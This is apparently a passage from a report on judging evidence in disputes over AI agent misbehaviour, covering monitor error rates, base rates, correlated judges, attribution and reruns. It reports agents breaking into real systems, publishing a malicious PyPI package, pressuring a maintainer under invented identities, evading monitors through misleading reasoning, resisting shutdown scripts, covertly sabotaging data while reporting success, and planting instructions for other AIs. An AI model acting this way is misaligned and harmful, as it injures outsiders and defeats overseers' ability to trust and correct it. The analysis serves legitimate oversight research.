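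The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A rule against logging in without permission could read:

(¬login U permission) ∨ □¬login

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". The rule holds if no login happens until permission arrives, or if no login ever happens.

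The program reads the labels in order and, after each one, works out what the rest of the log must still do to satisfy the rule. In the wholesaler's log, the request for a faster report and the opening of the settings file neither satisfy nor break the rule. The login follows without any earlier permission, so the program reports a violation at that entry. If the language model had labelled an earlier message as permission, the rule would have been permanently satisfied, and the program would not have flagged any later login, even to databases that the permission didn't cover. A usable rule would therefore have to name the database.

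Alamdari and colleagues found that TRAC detected violations of rules about order and timing better than language models that judged the whole log. Even when small models did the labelling, TRAC matched or beat the most advanced models acting as judges. In controlled experiments, language models became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules and kinds of event grew. This is a serious weakness for judging agent logs, which can be long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of TRAC that predicts violations and intervenes before they happen, which significantly reduced agents' violations while largely preserving their performance on the task.

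A developer can dispute a TRAC result more precisely than a general verdict, because the rule, the labels and the log entry that broke the rule can all be inspected. It could accept the rule, for example, but argue that the labelling model overlooked an email granting permission. But the labels still come from a language model, and if one is wrong, the program can apply the rule correctly and still reach a wrong result. Some accusations are also hard to write as rules. "The model deceived its user" would have to become a statement about particular events, and people would disagree about which ones. Even a simple rule such as "every valid invoice must eventually be paid" needs a deadline before a log can show that it was broken, because payment may still come after the log ends.

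### What AutoMonitor-Bench measured

To measure a monitor's error rates, researchers need logs for which they already know the right answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, assembled 1,505 pairs of model responses. Each pair contains a response with misbehaviour and an innocent response to the same kind of task, which makes 3,010 test samples. They cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

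- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include help with harmful requests and code that contains security flaws.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples) covers answers that a hint in the question has swayed. The researchers kept a case only if the model had answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming (876 samples) means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task. Two experts had to agree before a response counted as gaming.

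The researchers had 22 language models act as monitors. The best missed fewer than 10% of the misbehaving responses, and the worst missed about 70%. False-alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed few misbehaving responses but raised moderately more false alarms. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged an innocent response, whereas two Llama 3.1 models often did. Across all 22, models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false-alarm rate.

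Monitors detected safety and permission violations most easily and often missed sycophancy, which tends to be spread through a response. When the researchers told monitors to quote evidence for each flag, the monitors missed fewer safety violations, but their false alarms in that category rose sharply. A quotation may therefore make a flag look stronger than it is.

Training a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour mainly helped it detect those kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. That model missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. When they trained it on all the categories, its miss rate on a kind of gaming it had not seen was 70%, up from 49% before any training. A monitor's low error rate on one kind of misbehaviour is therefore weak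 evidence that its findings about another kind are correct.

The benchmark is probably easier than a real dispute in one respect. The researchers dropped cases in which they couldn't construct a clear pair of guilty and innocent responses, but real disputes are usually about unclear cases. Most samples are also short, from tens to several thousand tokens, and the study concentrated on cheaper models available by early 2026. Its rates of misses and false alarms don't apply to the stronger monitors that large developers use now, but the trade-off between the two probably does.

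Developers' own figures can be harder to interpret because they depend on what the developer counts as the right answer. Since June 2026, Claude has assessed many of its own conversations for harmful activity right after responding. On the model Fable 5, this self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, or 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower it.

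### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench contain misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is usually much rarer in real use, which makes a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a developer runs a monitor over a million logs, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. The base rate, or the share of logs that contain misbehaviour, is one in 10,000. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

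The monitor flags 90 of the 100 logs that contain misbehaviour. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 logs that don't, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about 0.9%. If the only evidence against a log is that the monitor flagged it, the log very probably contains no misbehaviour, even though the monitor sounds accurate.

Checking flagged logs with a second monitor can remove most of the false flags. If the second monitor is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 flagged logs that contain misbehaviour and only about 100 of the 9,999 that don't. About 45% of the remaining flags (81 of 181) are then correct, but the second monitor rejects nine flags that were also correct.

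Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences on whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

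A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models therefore supplied about as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, adding more models could never supply more information than about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same individual quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

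Using models from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603, and pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than the average pair from different companies. The nine models gave only 2.67 effective votes even on less ambiguous sentences, where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli got similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a test that involved choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

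These tasks are very different from reading agent logs for misbehaviour, so the correlation between monitors' errors could be higher or lower. But when misbehaviour is rare, even a moderate correlation makes agreement between two monitors much weaker evidence. If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate p and their errors have correlation φ, the chance that both flag the same innocent log is p² + φp(1 − p). With p at 1% and Kohli's 0.391, that is about 0.4%, or 40 times the figure for independent monitors. The table applies the same correlation to the million logs.

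| | Guilty logs flagged | Innocent logs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two monitors, independent errors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.391 | about 85 | about 3,970 | 2% |

So an accuser may add very little by reporting that a second model confirmed a flag. Giving the second reader different information probably helps more than giving the same log to a model from another company. If the first monitor flagged the wholesaler's login because it had no list of permitted databases, other models without the list are likely to make the same mistake, but a person who has the list won't.

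The base-rate argument helps a developer only when the flag came from a broad search. Suppose instead that the supplier knows exactly one of ten agent runs that night deleted its table. Before any monitor reads the logs, each run has a 10% chance of being the run that did it. A flag from the same monitor, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, raises that chance to 91%. A developer therefore needs to find out how the accuser came to examine the log.

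### From the share flagged to the true share

Some findings are rates, such as a claim that a model misbehaves in 2% of its runs. If the 2% is the share of logs that a monitor flagged, it includes false alarms and leaves out misbehaviour the monitor missed. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction also works for a monitor's flag rate.

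Let π be the true share of guilty logs, q the share flagged, Se the detection rate and Sp the specificity, or one minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a monitor flags 2% of logs and has a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the estimated share of logs that contain misbehaviour is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%, which is more than 11,000 logs in a million. If the specificity is one percentage point lower, at 98%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 97% the formula gives a negative share, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong for these logs.

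Correcting for a classifier's errors can substantially change the figures that developers publish about their own models. An Anthropic classifier flagged about 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then argues its way around it. Suppose, using invented rates, that the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the episodes without such reasoning and caught 90% of the episodes with it. The true share would then be about 0.6%.

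Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier than about comparisons between conditions. If a monitor has the same error rates on two sets of logs, false alarms raise both flagged shares, and much of their effect cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other. The difference between the flagged shares then equals the true difference multiplied by (detection rate + specificity − 1). With a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8.8 points. An accuser can therefore have good evidence that one model misbehaves more than another without having good evidence of how often either does. The comparison fails if the monitor makes more mistakes on one model's logs, for instance because that model writes longer reasoning.

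### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find these transcripts missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January.

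Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records of model training. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Using two stages saves a great deal of work, but an incident is found only if it passes both. Claude reviewed none of the other 472 million transcripts, so it would have missed any incident whose log contained no recognisable address, however well it reviewed the rest. The earlier failure was similar, since even a perfect monitor can't flag a transcript it isn't given.

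Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four out of four is also consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The test also lacked variety, because all four incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. A different kind of incident could have been harder to find.

The search is better evidence for the four incidents it found than for the absence of others. Staff could check those four against the full transcripts and contact the companies affected. The claim that there were no other serious cases depends on how often the two stages miss one. False alarms would also have been a practical problem, because even a 0.1% rate in the second stage would produce about 9,200 of them. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' work, and Anthropic's own tests showed that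 a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor.

### The model's reasoning as evidence

An agent's chain of thought may show the intention behind its commands. In the wholesaler's log, the line "there is a password here, try it" makes it much harder to describe the login as an accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without the chain of thought. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads logs after the event, would have flagged the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged none of the commands or their results.

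In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model's reasoning made the same monitor flag fewer actions. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the incident, the model described the internet it had reached as a simulation in its reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

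An examiner could therefore run a monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person read any log where the results differ. A person would then have read the logs of both incidents. This method would also produce more false alarms, because an innocent action can look suspicious without its explanation.

A separate dispute is whether a model's reasoning shows what it believed. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's commands, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in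 its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

That comparison suggests that the model could recognise the evidence, but not that it knew the truth and hid it. The fresh copies hadn't read the task description, which said there was no internet access. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but did find that its answers depended on who would supposedly read them. When researchers stopped the run and asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if they described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't see.

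In a dispute over such a log, a developer would quote the many passages about a simulation, and an accuser would quote the one where Mythos 5 wrote that a security check "smells like the REAL internet". Neither quotation would establish why the model acted as it did, because models don't always write down what influences them.

### Testing a monitor fairly

A fair test of a monitor starts by mixing planted cases, which are logs that contain known misbehaviour, with ordinary logs and counting how many of the planted cases the monitor flags. This is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, but the planted cases have to resemble the misbehaviour the model is accused of. A monitor that catches every planted piece of insecure code may still miss an agent that cheats on its test, as the trained model in AutoMonitor-Bench did.

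People then need to label a set of real logs without knowing which ones the monitor flagged, since a reviewer who has seen the flag may look for reasons to agree with it. They also need the facts that decide the case, such as who had permission to do what. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting how a test was set up. Anthropic's own study of the four incidents only partly met that standard. Staff read the outputs that their classifiers had flagged, which exposes false alarms, but they couldn't check by hand all the unflagged outputs, where any misses would be.

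To find misses, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged logs, which works well only when misbehaviour is common. In the example of a million logs, the monitor left about 990,000 unflagged, including ten that contained misbehaviour. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged logs at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of the ten. If the reviewer found none, the true share of unflagged logs containing misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%, or some 3,000 logs. Planted cases are more informative when misbehaviour is rare.

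The test logs should also resemble the disputed log in length, task, harness and model. A false-alarm rate measured on short chatbot conversations is a poor guide to the rate on a 30-hour hacking exercise, where almost every command would look suspicious in another setting. Even a well-matched test won't measure errors caused by altered logs if all its logs are genuine, and models often fail to detect such alterations.

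Every error rate should be reported with a confidence interval to show how much it could be off by chance. The ledger comparison that Dai and colleagues tested raised no false flags for invented entries in 84 unaltered logs. But a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3.5% would still raise none in 84 logs about 5% of the time (0.965^84 ≈ 0.05). A 3.5% rate would mean about 35,000 false flags in a million innocent logs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 innocent logs with no false flags. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

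In the example with 100 guilty logs in a million, even that isn't enough. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, and proving that a monitor's rate is that low would take about 33,000 innocent logs without one false alarm. Few accusers will have a test that large, so when misbehaviour is rare, a flag can only be a reason to examine the log, and the finding has to rest on what people can establish from the log itself. Detection rates also need confidence intervals. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 planted cases has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

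A developer that disputes a flag should ask the accuser for:

- the exact text that the monitor read, including whether it contained the model's reasoning and whether anyone had shortened it
- the monitor's instruction, model version, settings and threshold, and any changes the accuser made after seeing the first results
- the score of the disputed log, and the results of running the monitor on it several more times
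- the reason the accuser examined this log, how many others the monitor read and how many it flagged
- the detection and false-alarm rates for this kind of misbehaviour, with the number of logs behind each and a statement of whether they apply to actions or to whole logs
- the human reviewers' notes, including disagreements, and whether the reviewers knew about the flag
- if a second model confirmed the flag, how often the two models make the same mistakes and whether the second had any new information
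- permission to run the monitor on innocent logs of the same task, and on the disputed log with missing facts added, such as the wholesaler's list of permitted databases

Some of this material may already exist. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of the monitors that check its internal use of Claude. If the accuser used a commercial monitor, the vendor may have to supply the instruction and the test results.

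## Deciding whether the model, its instructions or the test setup was responsible

A genuine log and a correct flag show that something happened during a run, but not why. The developer could accept every line of the wholesaler's log and still deny that its model was to blame. Attribution means comparing the possible causes against the evidence. The table lists seven possible causes, each with a fact that would point to it in the wholesaler's case.

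| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model's own tendency | The model uses stray passwords in many different tasks, even when told not to |
| An ambiguous or impossible task | Nobody could have sped up the report without entering the supplier's database |
| A false statement in the instructions | The prompt described the database as a test copy |
| A misconfigured environment | The agent's computer should have had no connection to the supplier |
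| Missing safeguards | A filter that normally blocks such logins was off |
| A user | An engineer had told the agent to use any password it found |
| An intruder | Someone had planted an instruction in the settings file |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If the deletion needed both an open connection and a model that would use the password, then both caused it, and proving one doesn't rule out the other. Missing safeguards explain only part of any incident. For example, a filter that was off explains why nothing stopped the login, but not why the model tried to log in.

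### Four companies on the same tests

Irregular, the company behind the misconfigured tests described earlier, checks new models' hacking skills for several developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a fictional company and retrieve secret text called the flag. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

Models from at least two developers attacked the real website that shared a fictional target's name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI in a different exercise. In another, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional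 target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application.

All four companies blamed the setup. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration and wrote that the model had mistaken a real website for part of the simulation. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and, according to Fortune (2026), promised a full retrospective. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey report that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts responsibility for the name clash and adds that the case reveals nothing notable about any particular model.

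| Account | What was wrong with the setup | What the model did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Unintended internet access and an unlucky name | Models believed they were in a simulation |
| OpenAI | Misconfiguration and the same name clash | The model mistook a real site for part of the test |
| Meta | Misconfiguration by Irregular | The model exploited a weakness, as other companies' models had |
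| Anthropic, July | A misunderstanding with Irregular left access open | Claude believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated |
| Anthropic, September | The same misconfiguration | Claude reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |

The agreement about the setup is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI relied partly on Irregular's investigation. The developers also had a reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame their models. Anthropic's later account deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic named two faults in the model in addition to the operational failure. Nine days later, it withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

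Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes an objection from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The difference affects attribution because one unlucky name, though an accident, can't explain an attack on PyPI or a scan of 9,000 targets.

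Woodward also found three explanations in Irregular's post for the name clash: human error, a domain too obscure to notice, and the possibility that new domains appear after engineers design an exercise. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would fix only the last of these.

It is also unclear whether the internet connection was a mistake. An unnamed source told Axios that it was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, Irregular and its customers understood the test differently.

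The models' logs contain the prompts, so an investigator can check what each model was told about its target. Irregular says its instructions in the name-clash exercise gave the target's internal addresses, and Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because instructions can include the target's addresses without limiting the model to them. The logs also show which systems the model attacked and whether it wrote that they looked real. But they can't show whether someone left the connection open on purpose. To establish that, an investigator needs the network settings and the companies' messages to each other.

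A log also can't show what the model would have done with an honest prompt. The three Claude models offer a hint, because they reacted differently to the same false information. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of that conclusion, and the research model stopped. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

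### The AI Security Institute's tests

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) help to separate these causes because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in late July 2026 in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The 19 actions against outsiders mentioned earlier occurred in 10 of these runs.

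In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project and used invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

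AISI gives four contributing causes, three of which concern its own choices:

- The agent kept looking for a way to complete the task, including ways its operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- Internet access was open, and no monitor watched the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agent not to direct its internet access at outsiders or not to deceive people.

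The mistaken prompts can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A false claim about internet access can't fully explain it either, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders both in Irregular's test, where it had been told there was no internet, and in AISI's test, where it openly had access.

The results also differ sharply by model. Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which AISI tested 43 times, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested 35 times. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs between them. If the choice of model made no difference, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the 10 only about once in 3,000 times.

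That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts and files. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without that token, Sol's one bad run might have looked different. The comparison would also mislead if the mistaken prompts had gone mostly to Mythos 5. Even so, the setup alone doesn't explain such an uneven result well.

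AISI's agents also planted hidden instructions meant for other companies' AI systems. If one had obeyed, its log would have shown its model misbehaving, although the instruction came from an intruder. Its developer would have needed to find the planted text, remove it and check whether the misbehaviour stopped.

### Changing one thing and running the task again

A rerun is the most direct test of a suspected cause. The examiner changes that one factor, keeps the model version, prompt, tools and safeguards otherwise the same, and runs both setups many times. A single run of each isn't enough because a language model's output is partly random, so the same setup can produce different results.

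Suppose the developer in the wholesaler's case says the instructions were unclear. An examiner could run the task 50 times unchanged and 50 times with the sentence "Use only the wholesaler's own databases" added. If the model used the supplier's password in 10 of the original runs and in none of the others, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if the added sentence had no effect, all 10 would be in the original group only about once in 1,700 times. With 20 runs of each version, a result of four against none would occur by luck about once in 19 times, which is much weaker evidence.

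For long runs, an examiner can instead restart partway through. Anthropic did this with its incidents by cutting the transcript at a chosen action, editing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. Another model then classified what the first one did.

In Mythos 5's case, they added signs that the internet was real, such as details from genuine security certificates. At the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI attack, this raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that it might have reached the real package index and that it was "proceeding regardless". This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not attack only because it thought the internet was fake.

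The false statement in the prompt had some influence, because an unmistakable correction changed what Mythos 5 did. When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clear statement of permitted targets might well have prevented that incident, so the same kind of complaint about the prompt is a better defence for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5.

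The reruns also cast doubt on the encouraging part of Anthropic's July account, which was that the research model had decided to stop its attack. When researchers restarted the model's transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Restarting a test partway through can make the model more likely to misbehave, because the transcript it continues from may already show it behaving badly. Restarting from the beginning avoids this but takes far longer.

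### Why clean reruns prove little

A developer may respond to a finding by rerunning the task and reporting that the conduct did not recur. How much this shows depends on how often the conduct occurs. If it occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that none of n independent reruns will show it is (1 − p)^n. At AISI's overall rate of 10 in 122, there is about an 18% chance that none of twenty reruns would show it, since (112/122)^20 ≈ 0.18.

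That overall rate combines seven models, but a dispute is about one model, so the table uses the separate rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also includes Irregular's statement that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Chance that 20 reruns are all clean | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 10 in 122 | 18% | 36 |
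| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1% | 13 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 35 | 56% | 104 |
| Irregular, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | about 30,000 |

Twenty clean reruns would be good evidence that something had changed since Mythos 5's runs, but almost no evidence that anything had changed since Sol's. Sol's rate is also uncertain, because one bad run in 35 is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 15%.

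Irregular's figure may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves once it comes across a real target, because it includes advanced simulations in which the model never looked outside the test network. A developer that wants to show its model is unlikely to attack real companies should count only the runs in which the model found one.

A rerun that reproduces the conduct proves more than one that doesn't. If a model uses the supplier's password in even one rerun that has no intruder and no instruction to use passwords, then neither was necessary for the conduct. Reruns in which the model never uses the password show at most that the conduct is rare. The model can still be responsible for rare conduct, which will happen regularly if millions of people use the model.

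Reruns also have to preserve the conditions suspected of causing the behavior. If Irregular repeats its exercise with the internet connection closed, no model can attack a real website, however reckless it is. Repeating it with the connection open could harm another company, so researchers have to use a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct this time, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

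### When the model is no longer available

Once a developer withdraws a model, a customer or regulator with a complete log can read what happened but can't test an explanation by changing one thing and running the model again. The developer may still have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and could run the model privately.

Testing a newer model is a poor substitute for testing the one the finding is about. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation shows how much two versions can differ, so neither good behaviour nor a fault in the newer model shows that the older one behaved the same way.

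Some models are never available to outsiders. Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, and AISI says the models it tested are not on sale in the same configuration. In July, Anthropic was discussing with METR an outside review that would include access to all the transcripts and permission to run the models. Anyone who expects a dispute should ask for such access early, and ask the developer to preserve the exact model version, the harness, the prompts, the safeguard settings and a copy of the test environment.

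If nobody can run the model again, the accuser can still make a finding about what the model did in that case. A log may prove that the model logged in to a supplier's database, but it can't show that the model tends to misuse passwords or rule out that a different instruction would have prevented the login.

### Disputes over intent and wording

Calling a model's conduct "scheming", like calling it "sabotage" in the Keeper dispute, adds a claim about purpose. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised this habit in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same risks in claims about AI, where people can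 infer from one striking transcript a motive that the experiment never tested.

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Some readers took this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied.

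Palisade replied with further experiments in which some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and whether the prompt mentioned the model's survival. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it. The rest is disobedience, though a model might disobey to finish its task rather than to survive.

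Anthropic's 2026 experiments suggest another reason a model may ignore a clear instruction. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and reminded it to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The instruction was equally clear in both cases, and the difference can be explained without a hidden goal.

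More recent work on sabotage also addresses part of the criticism about anecdotes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each model in a simulated AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported success without mentioning the change. It wrote beforehand that it needed to "intervene subtly", and admitted the change only when a simulated manager asked direct questions.

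The researchers then repeated the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. They counted sabotage as covert only if the model secretly changed the work and presented it as legitimate. They counted cases where the model interfered but told the team separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did, although many interfered openly.

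This is better evidence than a single transcript. The definition depends on actions that a reader can check, and other models in the same situation mostly did not hide what they did. But 11 covert cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and a model with none could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Another language model, GPT-5.5, classified the runs, and the confidence intervals don't account for any mistakes it made.

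The scenario is a bigger limitation. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures, and they adjusted this one mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against ranking models by the results. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior. The study supports the conclusion that Gemini can deceive its operators in such a situation, but it can't be used to estimate how often Gemini does so in ordinary use.

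Critics also question how much a scenario's design determines the result. In another simulation from the study, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a safety concern at a fictional Anthropic, accepted the chief executive's decision to proceed, then coached an employee to leak the evidence. Its instructions included the line "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Maury Shenk, who runs the company Ordinary Wisdom, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as dangerous. Lynch replied that nobody had instructed Claude to leak or to coach anyone.

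The instruction invited Claude to act on its own judgement but didn't tell it how. Running the scenario without that instruction would show how much of the behaviour depended on it. If Claude still coached the employee, the prompt would be a much weaker excuse for its behaviour.

A finding is safer when it describes what the model did. Mythos 5 invented identities, but AISI calls its conduct "potentially deceptive" because it is still unsure what the agent believed, and deceiving a real person is different from playing a part in an exercise. Anthropic also changed its wording, from "motivated reasoning" in August to "biased reasoning" in September. The second term is a weaker claim, because researchers can measure a one-sided reading of the evidence without knowing what caused it.

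### What a model's own account is worth

A model's explanation of its conduct is easy to obtain, and both sides in a dispute will want to quote it. Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 shows how much a model's account depends on when someone asks for it. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI attack, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. The share then jumped to about 40% after the software replaced part of the transcript with a summary to save space, although the systems involved were no more real than before.

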